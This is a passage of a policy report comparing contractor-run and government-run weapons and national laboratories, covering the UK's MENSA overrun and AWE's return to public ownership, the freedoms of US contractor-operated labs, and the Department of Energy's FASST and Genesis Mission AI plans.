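The biggest identified cause was the ministry's decision to let construction start before all the designs were complete. AWE and ONR had divided the project into four stages to make safety approval easier, so engineers designed the mechanical and electrical systems separately from the building. The inside and outside of the building then did not match, and revising the plans took three years.

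The fees show how badly the contract worked. Until 2016, the contract counted work postponed to the following year as a saving and paid AWE a share. For example, if the ministry put off £10 million of work because it was short of money, AWE could earn a bonus even though the ministry would still have to pay for the work later. The ministry also kept paying management fees throughout the delays.

AWE had little reason to control its suppliers' costs either. In 2014, 91 percent of its supply contracts reimbursed whatever the supplier spent, and AWE passed the bills on to the ministry.

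Safety regulation added to the problem. AWE was legally responsible for a safe design, and ONR judged whether the design was safe enough. The ministry paid for the building but had no formal part in their discussions. In 2015 the ministry found that AWE had produced overly complex designs, including over-engineered blast doors. Nobody has calculated how much the extra complexity added to the project's total cost.

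### Whether the contractor was to blame

The ministry attributed only 8 percent of the increase directly to poor work by contractors. This figure is fairly convincing because the ministry had an interest in blaming them, but it probably understates their part. The auditors found that AWE had supervised its subcontractors badly, which led to inaccurate forecasts and complicated designs, and some of the resulting cost may appear under other headings. Almost a third of the increase is also unexplained because the ministry categorized it only as "other".

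The British ministry was even slower to notice trouble than federal officials had been with the uranium plant at Y-12. It did not recognize until late 2013 that projects approved in 2011 were progressing poorly, and it did not understand the scale of the problem until 2015. It had managed MENSA as part of a £20 billion weapons program, which made the building's own costs difficult to see.

The other two projects in the audit were at sites that private companies both owned and operated. Costs rose 45 percent at a Rolls-Royce reactor factory and 116 percent at a BAE Systems shipyard. The ministry had started building too early in both cases.

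In 1987, when the government still ran Aldermaston, auditors found that the ministry had signed contracts for new buildings there before designing the equipment to go inside them. It had no management plan for the work, and costs rose significantly. The National Audit Office called it "disappointing" that the ministry had made the same mistakes again more than 30 years later. The contractor's fees made MENSA's overrun worse, but contractor operation cannot have been the root cause, because the ministry had already made the same mistakes without a contractor.

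### The case for keeping the operator

The arrangement had started to improve by the time the ministry ended the contract. A new contract in 2016 set scope, schedule and costs for one to three years at a time and gave the ministry better information about spending. AWE moved 85 percent of its suppliers on to firm prices or target costs. An independent review in 2018 found much better governance. The MENSA building was complete by October 2019, though it still needed equipment and safety approval. Wallace credited the existing arrangement with bringing stability.

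Regulators had always judged the sites safe to operate, but ONR had been inspecting AWE more closely than usual for years, partly because it doubted the company's ability to produce good safety documents. A court fined AWE £1 million in 2018 over an electrical incident in 2017, and in 2020 ONR announced another prosecution over a 2019 incident. A 2017 review also found the new contract poorly suited to a long construction project like MENSA.

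Plant and Harries thought the old model had clear flaws but doubted that the ministry was ready to do better. The ministry had lost so much nuclear expertise that it relied on staff borrowed from AWE. They also noted that ministers had repeatedly postponed a decision on a new warhead, which probably made it harder to specify the buildings. They thought public ownership would probably help in one way, because freedom of information law would apply to AWE and the company would find it harder to withhold financial details as commercial secrets.

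In *NAO report on nuclear-regulated sites highlights need for investment in skills* (2020), Prospect, a union that represents AWE staff, credited unions, regulators and the ministry with the progress since 2016. On the day the transfer took effect, the government called the transition "constructive and effective," in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2021). The union's response, *Transfer of AWE back into public ownership has been a shambles* (2021), complained that AWE had failed to involve its workforce in the preparations. The dispute was over how managers handled the change, not whether the state should own the company.

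In 2020, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee took up the auditors' findings and criticized the ministry for repeating old mistakes and for contracts that left taxpayers with the risk.

### Results under public ownership

AWE's performance in its fourth year under the ministry was mixed. The table shows results from its accounts for the year to March 2025.

| Measure | Target | Result |
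|---|---|---|
| Planned milestones delivered | 100% | 94% |
| Priority orders delivered | At least 85% | 63% |
| Availability of the ten most sensitive major pieces of equipment | At least 85% | 62% |
| Shortage of staff against forecast need | Under 5% | 12% |
| Staff leaving during the year | No more than 8% | 6.4% |
| Injury rate, on a US measure | No more than 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Difference between spending and budget | Within 1% | 8.3% under |

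Delivery was improving. AWE had met 85 percent of its milestones the year before, and its on-time delivery across all orders rose from 78 to 89 percent. These are AWE's own figures, and managers helped choose the milestones, so the trend is more informative than the scores. Old facilities that broke down or had to stop for safety checks caused most of the missed priority orders and idle equipment.

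The clearest outside evidence of improvement comes from the safety regulator, ONR, which returned Aldermaston to routine inspection on March 6, 2025, after more than ten years of extra attention. It cited better leadership, decision-making and internal checks. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-2025 published* (2025) lists the change among the regulator's achievements. Public ownership may have helped, but so did years of maintenance and of dismantling old facilities, and some of that work began under the contractors.

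AWE's workforce, including agency staff and people on loan, grew 19 percent in a year to about 9,200, but AWE still had fewer people than it had forecast it would need. In November 2025 it announced a redundancy program to change its structure.

Costs are harder to judge. AWE's revenue, nearly all of which comes from the ministry, rose 18 percent to £2.15 billion. Most of the increase came from a larger program, especially in construction, so it does not show that the same work became more expensive. AWE also reported £34 million of efficiency savings, about 1.6 percent of revenue. It spent £190 million less than its original budget, mainly because it paused some construction to look for cheaper or faster methods. Until the construction is finished, nobody can tell whether the pause saved money or only delayed the spending, as earlier postponements at MENSA did.

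AWE earned only £2.2 million in fees that year, about 0.1 percent of its revenue, and the money stayed within a company the ministry owns. Under the old contract, cost increases at MENSA alone produced £97 million in extra fees.

AWE's internal auditors have been less satisfied than its safety regulator. They gave its overall controls only "limited assurance" in each of the first four years because they found significant weaknesses in some areas. They attributed much of this to the company still adapting to public-sector requirements, with unclear responsibilities and outdated policies. They gave the financial controls a much better rating, "substantial assurance." AWE had introduced those controls in 2017 to comply with an American law that applied because Lockheed Martin controlled its parent company.

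### What a change of owner could fix

Public ownership ended the practice of paying an operator more when work ran late. It did not change who paid for overruns, since the ministry had already carried nearly all of that risk. AWE still holds the licenses, ONR still judges safety and the ministry still pays, so an overcautious design could still be expensive. The ministry now appoints the board that approves AWE's plans, which should make such designs easier to challenge if the ministry employs enough experts.

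The ministry also gave up the chance to replace a bad operator through competition, although that chance was already small. AWE's directors say that bringing in another operator would require lengthy regulatory approval, and no other organization in Britain can make nuclear warheads.

Detailed results cover less than four years of public ownership, compared with 28 years under contractors. MENSA's final cost will not settle which performed better either, because the forecast had already reached £1.8 billion before the transfer.

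The next round of construction will be a better test. The government has committed £15 billion to the warhead program during the current Parliament, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Britain commits £15 billion to sovereign nuclear warhead programme* (2026). Part of this will pay for a ten-year rebuild of Aldermaston, where more than half of the 1,200 buildings date from before 1960. *Plans for 10-year nuclear weapons factory rebuild* (Hinman, 2026) reported that AWE would apply for planning permission this winter and expected the main construction to start within two to three years. The new buildings must be ready to make Britain's next warhead, so the ministry will again be under pressure to start construction before the designs are finished.

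## Does contractor operation keep the agility of a private firm?

Britain's AWE kept much of its freedom over pay after the state took over its operator. Conversely, a laboratory with a private operator can lack many of a private firm's freedoms.

Agility is easier to test as a set of separate abilities: to set pay, hire and dismiss staff, buy equipment, move money to new ideas, take technical risks and stop failing work. Supporters of contractor operation argue that freedom from civil service rules, long contracts and managers borrowed from the parent organization make these things easier. Critics reply that approvals, audits and fear of mistakes have removed much of the advantage. They add that a laboratory gets no market signal when it is failing and has no shares to offer its staff.

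*Federal Security Laboratory Governance Panels* (Howieson, Clavin and Sedenberg, 2013), written for the White House science office, compares government-run and contractor-run laboratories based on consultations with about 70 laboratory leaders, agency officials and outside experts. The panelists knew of excellent and poor laboratories under each arrangement and advised against converting them all to one. This is only expert opinion, and the researchers worked at an FFRDC. But many of the panelists had run laboratories, and they were specific about where the arrangements differ.

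### How pay is set

Most federal scientists are on a pay scale capped just under $200,000, although some defense laboratories have experimental systems that can pay more. Paying much more takes special permission, such as the White House's *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce*, which allowed basic pay of up to about $400,000 for as many as 400 federal jobs in investment programs. A private employer can pay whatever it can afford. OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still a small nonprofit.

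A laboratory's operator has more freedom than an agency but much less than a company. Under *970.3102-506 Compensation for personal services*, a Department of Energy procurement rule, the operator normally sets each employee's pay, within policies and total amounts for raises approved by the department. A federal contracting officer must approve pay above a set threshold.

For years, operators needed approval for much more than this. The Department of Energy's *DOE-H-2001 Employee Compensation* (2017), a standard contract clause, required them to submit bonus programs and any major change in how they paid people for approval. They also needed approval for raises above the average increase in a national salary survey. Every two years, each operator had to compare its benefits with those of at least 15 other organizations. If its benefits were worth over 5 percent more, the operator normally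 had to propose a way to reduce them.

Federal reviewers judged pay mainly by market surveys. Gonzalez (2024), in *Approval Procedures for Fiscal Year (FY) 2025*, told contracting officers to expect raises of about 3.8 percent. Program managers could consider how many people were quitting or rejecting job offers, but those numbers did not count as evidence that higher pay was reasonable. A laboratory losing programmers to technology companies therefore had to show that the surveys supported a raise, though it could pay above the middle of the market for skills it had classified as critical.

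The department removed most of these approvals in 2025, after a March memorandum from Energy Secretary Chris Wright. It told contracting officers to put a shorter clause into the contracts by June 30 (Department of Energy, *PF 2025-31 Revisions to Employee Compensation*, 2025). Operators no longer need yearly approval for their pay plans. They must still get approval for pension changes that would add to the government's long-term debts, and auditors check pay every year. The government can refuse to reimburse costs that the operator cannot adequately support (Department of Energy, *DOE-H-2001 Employee Compensation*, 2025). Operators can now act faster, but they may learn only after paying a salary that they have to cover part of it themselves.

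Some contracts keep tighter limits. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* caps each other employee's salary plus bonus at the director's reimbursed base salary. If that salary were $500,000, a researcher with a $400,000 salary and a $150,000 bonus would be $50,000 over the limit, and the operator would have to pay the difference unless the contracting officer made an exception. This makes it hard to pay a star researcher more than the boss, which AI companies often do.

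Congress also limits how much of any contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse. The ceiling began at $487,000 in 2014 and has since risen above $600,000, with narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. An operator can pay more out of its fee, but giving 100 researchers an extra $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, more than Honeywell's whole fee for running Sandia in fiscal year 2022.

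Contractor status also doesn't fully protect staff from budget politics. In December 2010 the Department of Energy (2010) used its power over pay plans to freeze contractor employees' pay, in line with the administration's goal of saving money on government-funded work.

### Hiring and dismissing people

Operators have the most freedom in deciding whom to employ. Howieson and colleagues' panelists said that contractor-run laboratories could dismiss researchers who did poor work promptly, and much more easily than government-run laboratories could. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which the panelists often cited as a model, ranks its scientists and engineers to keep standards high. JPL used the same freedom when it cut more than a fifth of its staff in 20 months.

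Government-run laboratories are also subject to orders that cover the whole civil service. In early 2025 the Secretary of Defense froze civilian hiring except for essential jobs (Department of Defense, 2025). The freeze did not cover Lincoln Laboratory's staff, because they work for MIT rather than the department.

But the panelists thought contractor-run laboratories tended to cost their customers more than government-run ones, because they spent more on staff. Contractor operation also cannot speed up security clearances, which the government grants, generally only to US citizens. At the weapons laboratories, waiting for a clearance can delay a new employee's real work by months.

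There is little evidence yet on whether the 2025 changes have made hiring faster. Zhang (2025), in *DOE Eases Regulation of National Labs*, reported that Kimberly Sawyer, director of the Jefferson Lab in Virginia, said the changes could cut the time needed to bring in key staff by up to 40 percent. This was a forecast by a director who wanted the rules relaxed. John Wagner, director of the Idaho laboratory, told Zhang that the aim was to remove paperwork rather than to change pay dramatically.

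### Buying equipment

A government-run laboratory normally has to use formal federal procedures for purchases above $350,000. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, which has up to 100 days to decide, and the law usually suspends the contract in the meantime. An operator uses its own purchasing system. The Department of Energy approves the system, expects it to follow good commercial practice and must consent to some large purchases. GAO does not usually hear protests about an operator's purchases. The operator still has to document its prices and meet federal requirements, such as rules on small businesses and American-made goods.

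A private company can skip nearly all of this. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI reported that it had installed 100,000 AI chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer took about three years from the contract announcement in May 2019 to its record speed in 2022. The comparison exaggerates the effect of purchasing rules, because xAI bought chips already in production, while Frontier's processors were still in development when the laboratory ordered them. But xAI's owners could commit billions of dollars without waiting for Congress to appropriate the money, which no operator can do with government funds.

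### Laboratory-directed research

Laboratories fund their own ideas mainly through Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). A laboratory adds a percentage to the cost of nearly all its work and spends the money on projects its scientists propose. At Livermore's rate in fiscal year 2025, a customer whose work cost $10 million would have paid about $592,000 more for LDRD.

Almost since the laboratories were founded, the Atomic Energy Commission let them spend some money at their own discretion to keep good scientists and respond quickly to discoveries. The Department of Energy made this a formal program in 1985 and gave it its present name in 1991. The limit on this spending was 8 percent from 2006 until Congress cut it to 6 percent in 2014. Congress later required the three weapons laboratories to spend between 5 and 7 percent.

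The table uses figures from the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The last column is total spending divided by the number of projects.

| Laboratory | LDRD spending | Share of cost base | Projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | $265.4 million | 5.48% | 536 | $495,000 |
| Los Alamos | $227.3 million | 5.54% | 443 | $513,000 |
| Livermore | $176.8 million | 5.92% | 247 | $716,000 |
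| Oak Ridge | $65.4 million | 3.07% | 217 | $301,000 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | $29.3 million | 2.43% | 121 | $242,000 |
| National Energy Technology Laboratory (government-run) | $3.1 million | 1.13% | 33 | $95,000 |
| Fermilab | $3.0 million | 0.74% | 28 | $108,000 |
| All 17 laboratories | $1,006.8 million | 4.25% | 2,648 | $380,000 |

The weapons laboratories spent two-thirds of the money. The other 14 spent an average of 2.9 percent of their cost base, less than half of what the law allowed, so the legal limit did not keep most of them from spending more. A higher rate makes a laboratory's work more expensive for its customers and leaves less for the research they ordered.

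A laboratory does not need to be contractor-operated to have this kind of program. In a law passed in December 2020, Congress gave the same authority to the government-run National Energy Technology Laboratory, which in 2025 spent a larger share on LDRD than contractor-run Fermilab did. The Defense Department's own laboratories had similar programs by 2013, though Howieson and colleagues' panelists thought the laboratories were not using them fully.

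The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), an order approved on August 5, ended the requirement that federal officials review and agree to every LDRD project before it could begin. The field office now authorizes the program as a whole. It must approve the laboratory's plan at least every five years, and whenever the method of choosing projects changes significantly. The laboratory picks the projects through its own technical reviews, and individual researchers or small teams should propose a significant number of them.

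The order still limits what the money can pay for. Projects must be relevant to the department's missions and should normally be fairly small and last no more than 36 months. A laboratory may not use LDRD to add money to work that Congress or a customer already funds, to pay for major construction, or to buy general equipment unless a project clearly needs it and the laboratory has none available. With a few exceptions, it also may not start a project that will need other money to reach its technical goals.

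This last rule stops laboratories from committing the government to large programs by starting them small. It also means that a director can test a promising idea but needs a sponsor to expand it. The head of an AI company, by contrast, can move most of the firm's computers and staff to a method that works.

Evidence about results is much weaker than evidence about spending. Howieson and colleagues' panelists considered LDRD a powerful way to attract talent and enter new fields. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY24 Annual Report*, the program's acting director credited it with contributing to energy security and helping protect computer networks and spacecraft. Both judgments come from people who benefit from the program. A fair test would also follow failed projects and compare successful ones with similar research that other agencies funded.

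The laboratories spent $782.5 million on the program's 2,403 projects in fiscal year 2022, according to the Department of Energy (2024). In fiscal year 2025 they spent 29 percent more (without adjusting for inflation) on only 10 percent more projects.

### Taking risks and stopping failed work

Outside LDRD, laboratory managers have lost much of their freedom to take risks. Howieson and colleagues' panelists recalled that the weapons laboratories once had large general research budgets, which Congress and the agencies have since divided up. An operator may have a 20-year relationship with its sponsor and still depend on yearly funding for each project, which weakens the claim that long contracts let laboratories plan far ahead.

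Some panelists thought the laboratories had been slow to enter fields such as cybersecurity and quantum computing. Others blamed shifting national priorities rather than a lack of agility. The complaint was about both government-run and contractor-run laboratories, so contractor operation had not clearly helped.

Fear of error is a problem under both arrangements, since one accident often brings new rules for every laboratory. The degree of supervision varies, however. Panelists pointed out that NASA had about 30 federal employees at JPL, while Livermore had 130 for a budget of similar size. Part of the difference is justified because Livermore works with plutonium and JPL does not, but a sponsor can still choose to supervise a contractor lightly.

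Laboratories can easily stop small projects, and under the 36-month norm most LDRD work ends unless somebody finds a reason to continue it. But the sponsor and Congress decide whether large programs continue. In 2014 the Energy Department proposed halting construction of a plutonium disposal plant at Savannah River that it now wants to convert to pit production. Congress kept funding construction, and the department did not end the contract until October 2018. An operator that is reimbursed for its costs has little financial reason to press for an earlier end.

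Closing whole laboratories is also possible but usually takes political action. The number of FFRDCs has fallen from a peak of 74 around 1970 to 41, partly because Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a military purpose. The commissions that close military bases have been the main way to close government-run defense laboratories. One commission led to the merger of nine Army laboratories after 1991.

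Private firms can be slow to recognize failure too. Apple worked on a car for about ten years, and reportedly spent more than $10 billion, before canceling the project in February 2024. But once its executives had decided, they could end the work at once and move many of the engineers to AI. Investors or falling sales can also force a company to end a failing project, whereas a laboratory with one government customer may never face that pressure.

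### The response to Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic showed how fast the laboratories could work when everyone agreed on the goal. In February 2020 two Oak Ridge researchers used the laboratory's Summit supercomputer to screen more than 8,000 chemical compounds and identified 77 that might interfere with the virus. JPL engineers, who normally build spacecraft, designed a simple ventilator in 37 days, and regulators authorized it for emergency use on April 30. The Energy Department also coordinated its 17 laboratories' work on testing, treatments and the spread of the disease.

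Speed did not guarantee a useful result. Oak Ridge's list was only a starting point for laboratory tests, and the worst of the feared ventilator shortage had passed by the time companies could make JPL's design in large numbers.

Government-run laboratories produced both a greater success and a worse failure. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health worked with Moderna on a vaccine that entered human trials on March 16, 66 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits in early February and took weeks to correct them. The vaccine depended on years of earlier research and a private partner ready to manufacture it, which seem to have mattered more than whether the scientists were civil servants.

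All of these efforts had emergency money and unusual public support, so they are a poor guide to an ordinary year.

### Which freedoms remain

| Ability | Position of a contractor-run laboratory in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hiring and dismissing staff | Largely survives, except where jobs need clearances |
| Setting pay | Eroded, then partly restored in 2025, but limits on reimbursement remain |
| Buying equipment | Survives for routine purchases, while the largest depend on federal approval and funding |
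| Moving money to new ideas | Stronger since August 2026 for small projects, weak for large ones |
| Taking technical risks | Eroded outside LDRD by divided budgets and closer supervision |
| Stopping large programs | Never belonged to the operator |
| Raising capital or giving staff a share in the laboratory | Never existed under cost reimbursement |

The benefit of a contractor's management skill is harder to place in the table because it depends on what the laboratory lacks. AT&T's managers helped Sandia when it was new, but Bechtel's managers did not prevent serious accidents at Los Alamos.

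The freedoms restored since 2025 are also easy to withdraw, because they came from a secretary's memorandum and a revised order rather than a new law. A later secretary could require approval of LDRD projects again by changing the directive. Wagner told Zhang that the earlier contract requirements had "started creeping in" over time.

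## The Department of Energy's plans for AI at the national laboratories

The Department of Energy has announced two large plans for AI at its laboratories since 2024. Congress never passed the bill that would have authorized the first. The second, the Genesis Mission, began by presidential order in November 2025 and has mostly given scientists access to tools that companies built. Both plans are about using AI for science and security, and neither would put a frontier AI developer under government ownership.

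### The 2024 initiative

In May 2024 the department announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk asked people to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry," according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024).

In July, the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed preparing data from the laboratories' research facilities for AI training and building more energy-efficient supercomputers. The laboratories' 40,000 scientists and other researchers would then use the data and supercomputers to develop foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The department also wanted to study how AI systems behave at large scale and how to make them safe.

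The administration requested $455 million, but an analyst told Axios that the work would need far more. Utility Dive reported that a bipartisan Senate bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. The software industry's main trade association, SIIA (2024), called FASST one of the government's most significant efforts on AI.

The bill reached the full Senate's calendar on November 21, 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), but it expired without further action when that Congress ended in January 2025. If it had passed, Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

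### What the president ordered in 2025

President Trump signed the Genesis Mission order on November 24, 2025, to apply AI to scientific problems such as fusion energy, new materials and microchips. That purpose is much narrower than the order's own comparison suggests, since *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) likens the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

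The energy secretary has to build and run a shared platform that gives researchers supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI agents and models specialized in particular fields. It should also connect them to robotic laboratories where AI can direct experiments. The order set these deadlines, counted here from the day the president signed it:

| Task for the energy secretary | Due |
|---|---|
| List at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance | January 23, 2026 |
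| Identify the computers, storage and networks available | February 22, 2026 |
| Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more | March 24, 2026 |
| Review the laboratories' capacity for AI-directed experiments | July 22, 2026 |
| Try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on one challenge | August 21, 2026 |
| Send the president a first yearly report | November 24, 2026 |

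The order provided no money. Congress had already given the department $150 million, available through 2026, for the laboratories to develop AI models with industry, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### The first year of the Genesis Mission

In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at the laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). It then invited research teams from any kind of institution to compete for $293 million.

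The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) listed 278 winning projects in July. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The largest was a three-year, $60 million project to make nuclear power stations faster to build and cheaper to run. In October, the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) listed 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones, and put the first year's total at 297 projects.

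Other agencies are also paying for the Genesis Mission. Washenko (2026) put the whole effort at $5 billion in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*.

Companies have also promised large contributions, mostly in products. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that by July the Genesis Mission's partners had committed over $800 million in computing, access to models, expertise and direct funding. Eleven companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia accounted for $1 billion of this, AMD for $500 million and OpenAI for $200 million. These figures probably overstate what the companies are giving up, because a credit costs the supplier less than its listed value if the computers would otherwise have been idle.

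The department showed the platform to an audience in Washington on July 22, a month before the deadline. It played a recorded video after several delays, which disappointed some attendees, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). In the video, a researcher picks a commercial model, generates an access key and starts work without waiting for a purchase to go through. People from different institutions can also use a single login, which took months of technical and administrative work to set up. These features are useful, but a recording is weak evidence that the whole system works.

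The stated goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. It will be hard to tell whether that has happened, because papers per dollar at a single laboratory can vary more than tenfold depending on which spending is counted.

Some of the money may also come at the expense of other research. In November 2026, Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, warned in Tech Policy Press's *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the mission could not replace the work of other science agencies.

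### What the laboratories have and what they lack

The laboratories have decades of experimental data that AI companies cannot find on the internet. The laboratories can also create new data by simulating nuclear reactions or the aging of materials. CSIS describes a possible cycle in which AI helps design simulations, supercomputers run them, and the results train better AI. Much of the archived data still needs cleaning and labeling before it can be used to train a model.

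The weapons laboratories also have guarded sites, classified networks and thousands of employees with security clearances. A new government organization would need years to build the same resources.

The national laboratories have less computing capacity for AI than frontier developers do. Tech Policy Press reported that Gil has been vocal about a gap in the government's AI computing capacity. Solstice, a machine planned for Argonne, is supposed to have 100,000 Nvidia chips, about as many as xAI installed in Memphis in 2024, though Solstice's will be a newer generation. The laboratories' exascale computers are very fast, but scientists mostly share them among many projects instead of devoting one to a single model for months.

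Existing computers are also hard to use together. Pacific Northwest alone has more than 500 computing environments with different staff, procedures and security levels, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Enters a ‘Storming Phase’ Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). And limits on how much contractor pay the government reimburses make it hard to hire people who have trained frontier models.

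### Models the laboratories have trained themselves

Laboratory scientists were already training their own models before the Genesis Mission. A model's size is usually given in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The table shows the largest sizes the teams reported, though a team may not have trained its largest version as fully as the smaller ones.

| Model | Laboratory | Subject | Parameters |
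|---|---|---|---|
| GenSLMs (2022) | Argonne | Genomes | 25 billion |
| FORGE (2023) | Oak Ridge | Scientific papers | 26 billion |
| ORBIT (2024) | Oak Ridge | Weather and climate | 113 billion |
| AuroraGPT, early version | Argonne | General and scientific text | 7 billion |

The leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their best models, so the easiest comparison is with Llama 3.1, which Meta released openly in July 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Oak Ridge had about 257 billion tokens for FORGE.

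Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per training token. By this estimate, FORGE took at most 4 × 10²² operations and Llama 3.1 took about 3.6 × 10²⁵, or 900 times as many. Llama 3.1 is now far behind the best commercial models, so the gap is probably larger today.

This is at least partly due to limited computer time and data rather than a lack of technical skill. Oak Ridge researchers have run a trillion-parameter model on Frontier long enough to test the training software, but did not train it to completion, which would have taken far more of both than a normal research project gets.

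A small model can still be the best one for a particular job. Brookhaven is leading a three-year project to build a model of the US electric grid, with contributions from more than 150 organizations. Bennet (2026) reported in *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model* that the model should run a billion simulations a day of what happens when new customers draw power. Utilities are supplying real operating data, which matters more for this job than the ability to write essays or software.

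### Models and machines from companies

The laboratories rely on companies for general-purpose AI. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer, which it moved to a classified network in 2025. According to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), the startup Reflection AI agreed in May 2026 to supply the laboratories with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

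In August 2026 the department announced Genesis-Science-1, which it called its first open-weight model for scientific research. The model is mainly the work of a company, Arcee AI, a small American developer. *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (Arcee AI, 2026) states that Arcee obtains the computing power and trains the model, while the laboratories provide data, choose realistic research tasks and judge the results. The model is meant to update old scientific software and manage long series of simulations, while people approve decisions about safety, security and publication.

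The department buys supercomputers in much the same way, by working out the specifications with the vendors. In July 2026 NNSA gave details of two machines for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia are helping to design. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) gives 2027 and 2028 as the dates for full deployment. Both machines can run traditional simulations and AI agents. Nvidia and Oracle are building Solstice and a smaller machine, Equinox, for Argonne.

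### Testing models for nuclear and biological risks

The laboratories have a stronger claim to lead in testing. US law treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody produces it, so an AI company's staff cannot properly check whether a model's answer about a warhead is correct, but a weapon designer at Livermore or Los Alamos can.

Anthropic began working with NNSA in 2024 to test whether its Claude models could reveal dangerous nuclear information. In October of that year, President Biden directed the department to develop classified tests of models' nuclear and radiological risks. In 2025 Anthropic and NNSA announced a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology, such as how to build a bomb, from harmless ones, such as how a reactor works. The filter was 96 percent accurate in early tests.

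In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study to measure whether a model that could see and speak helped people carry out ordinary biology laboratory tasks, such as growing cells. This is a better test of the model's danger than a written exam, because much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lies in the practical work.

These tests inform companies and the government, but they do not give a laboratory the power to stop a release. The laboratories now depend on free computing and software from some of the companies whose models they examine. As FFRDCs, they must stay objective and avoid conflicts of interest, so the department should keep the testers separate from the staff who manage the partnerships.

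### Who owns the models, machines and data

Who owns a model depends on the agreement. When laboratory staff use a closed commercial model through the platform, the company keeps the model and can change or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, the laboratory can keep its own copy for years and adapt it to a specialized field. Arcee AI gives this as its main reason for releasing the weights of Genesis-Science-1, and also promises a technical report.

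The Genesis order required the department to write clear policies on patents, licenses and trade secrets, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments. Under an ordinary cooperative research agreement, each side usually owns what its own people invent, and the company can negotiate a license to the laboratory's inventions. These agreements work fairly well for a new battery material but are less suited to a model that a company trained partly on government data, because nobody can say how much of the model's ability came from that data.

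The government has traditionally owned the laboratories' supercomputers. For two machines at Oak Ridge announced in October 2025, the department described a different arrangement, in which AMD and its partners provide capital and share the computing time. This gets machines sooner than waiting for Congress would, but the government gives up some of the computing time.

### More partners, more ways in

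Joint work with universities and companies gives spies more targets. CSIS warned in 2025 that hackers could avoid a well-guarded weapons laboratory and steal the same data from a university or cloud company with weaker security. It recommended keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories and rigorously checking everyone else's identity. The single login makes those checks more important because one stolen account could give access to several institutions' resources. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was still devising its plan for cybersecurity and vetting users.

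The commentary also warns that a foreign government might break into a shared system just to copy a company's model, and that American officials might mistake this for an attempt to spy on nuclear weapons and retaliate more strongly than they otherwise would. The scenario is plausible but speculative, and the think tank cites no case of it happening.

Putting a model inside a weapons laboratory could also help protect its weights from theft, because a classified network is harder to reach than a company's ordinary servers. But Los Alamos repeatedly lost track of classified files in the 2000s, so guards and clearances do not guarantee that the weights will stay there.

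### Could the department lead frontier development?

There is a good case for giving the department a bigger role in scientific AI, because it can combine data, simulations and experiments in ways that few companies can match, and it can pay for work with no obvious customer. Reflection AI goes further and argues that scientific discovery requires open models. The company has a commercial interest in that claim because it makes open models, and Los Alamos already does research with OpenAI's closed ones.

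*Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student essay published by the Alexander Hamilton Society, argues that the Genesis Mission cannot produce artificial general intelligence because it is a scientific platform with no way to coordinate industry's investment and construction. The essay proposes a company-led consortium with matching federal funds. Congress would vote every five years on whether to continue it. The companies would compete on products but share research on safety and testing.

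The essay is right about the scale of the problem. It cites an OpenAI projection of $115 billion in spending from 2024 to 2029, almost ten times the $12 billion that the failed Senate bill would have authorized for FASST over five years. A larger appropriation could buy chips and electricity, but the department would still need people who know how to train a frontier model, and most of them work for the companies that now supply its tools.

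## Could a nationalized AI developer be run this way?

The government could try to get those people by taking over a company that employs them and hiring an operator to run it. Several authors have proposed a national AI project, but most say little about who would manage it day to day.

### What the proposals say about an operator

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three forms a national project could take: nationalizing existing developers, starting a new government project, or forming a partnership with companies. The government could hire a contractor to run the project under any of these.

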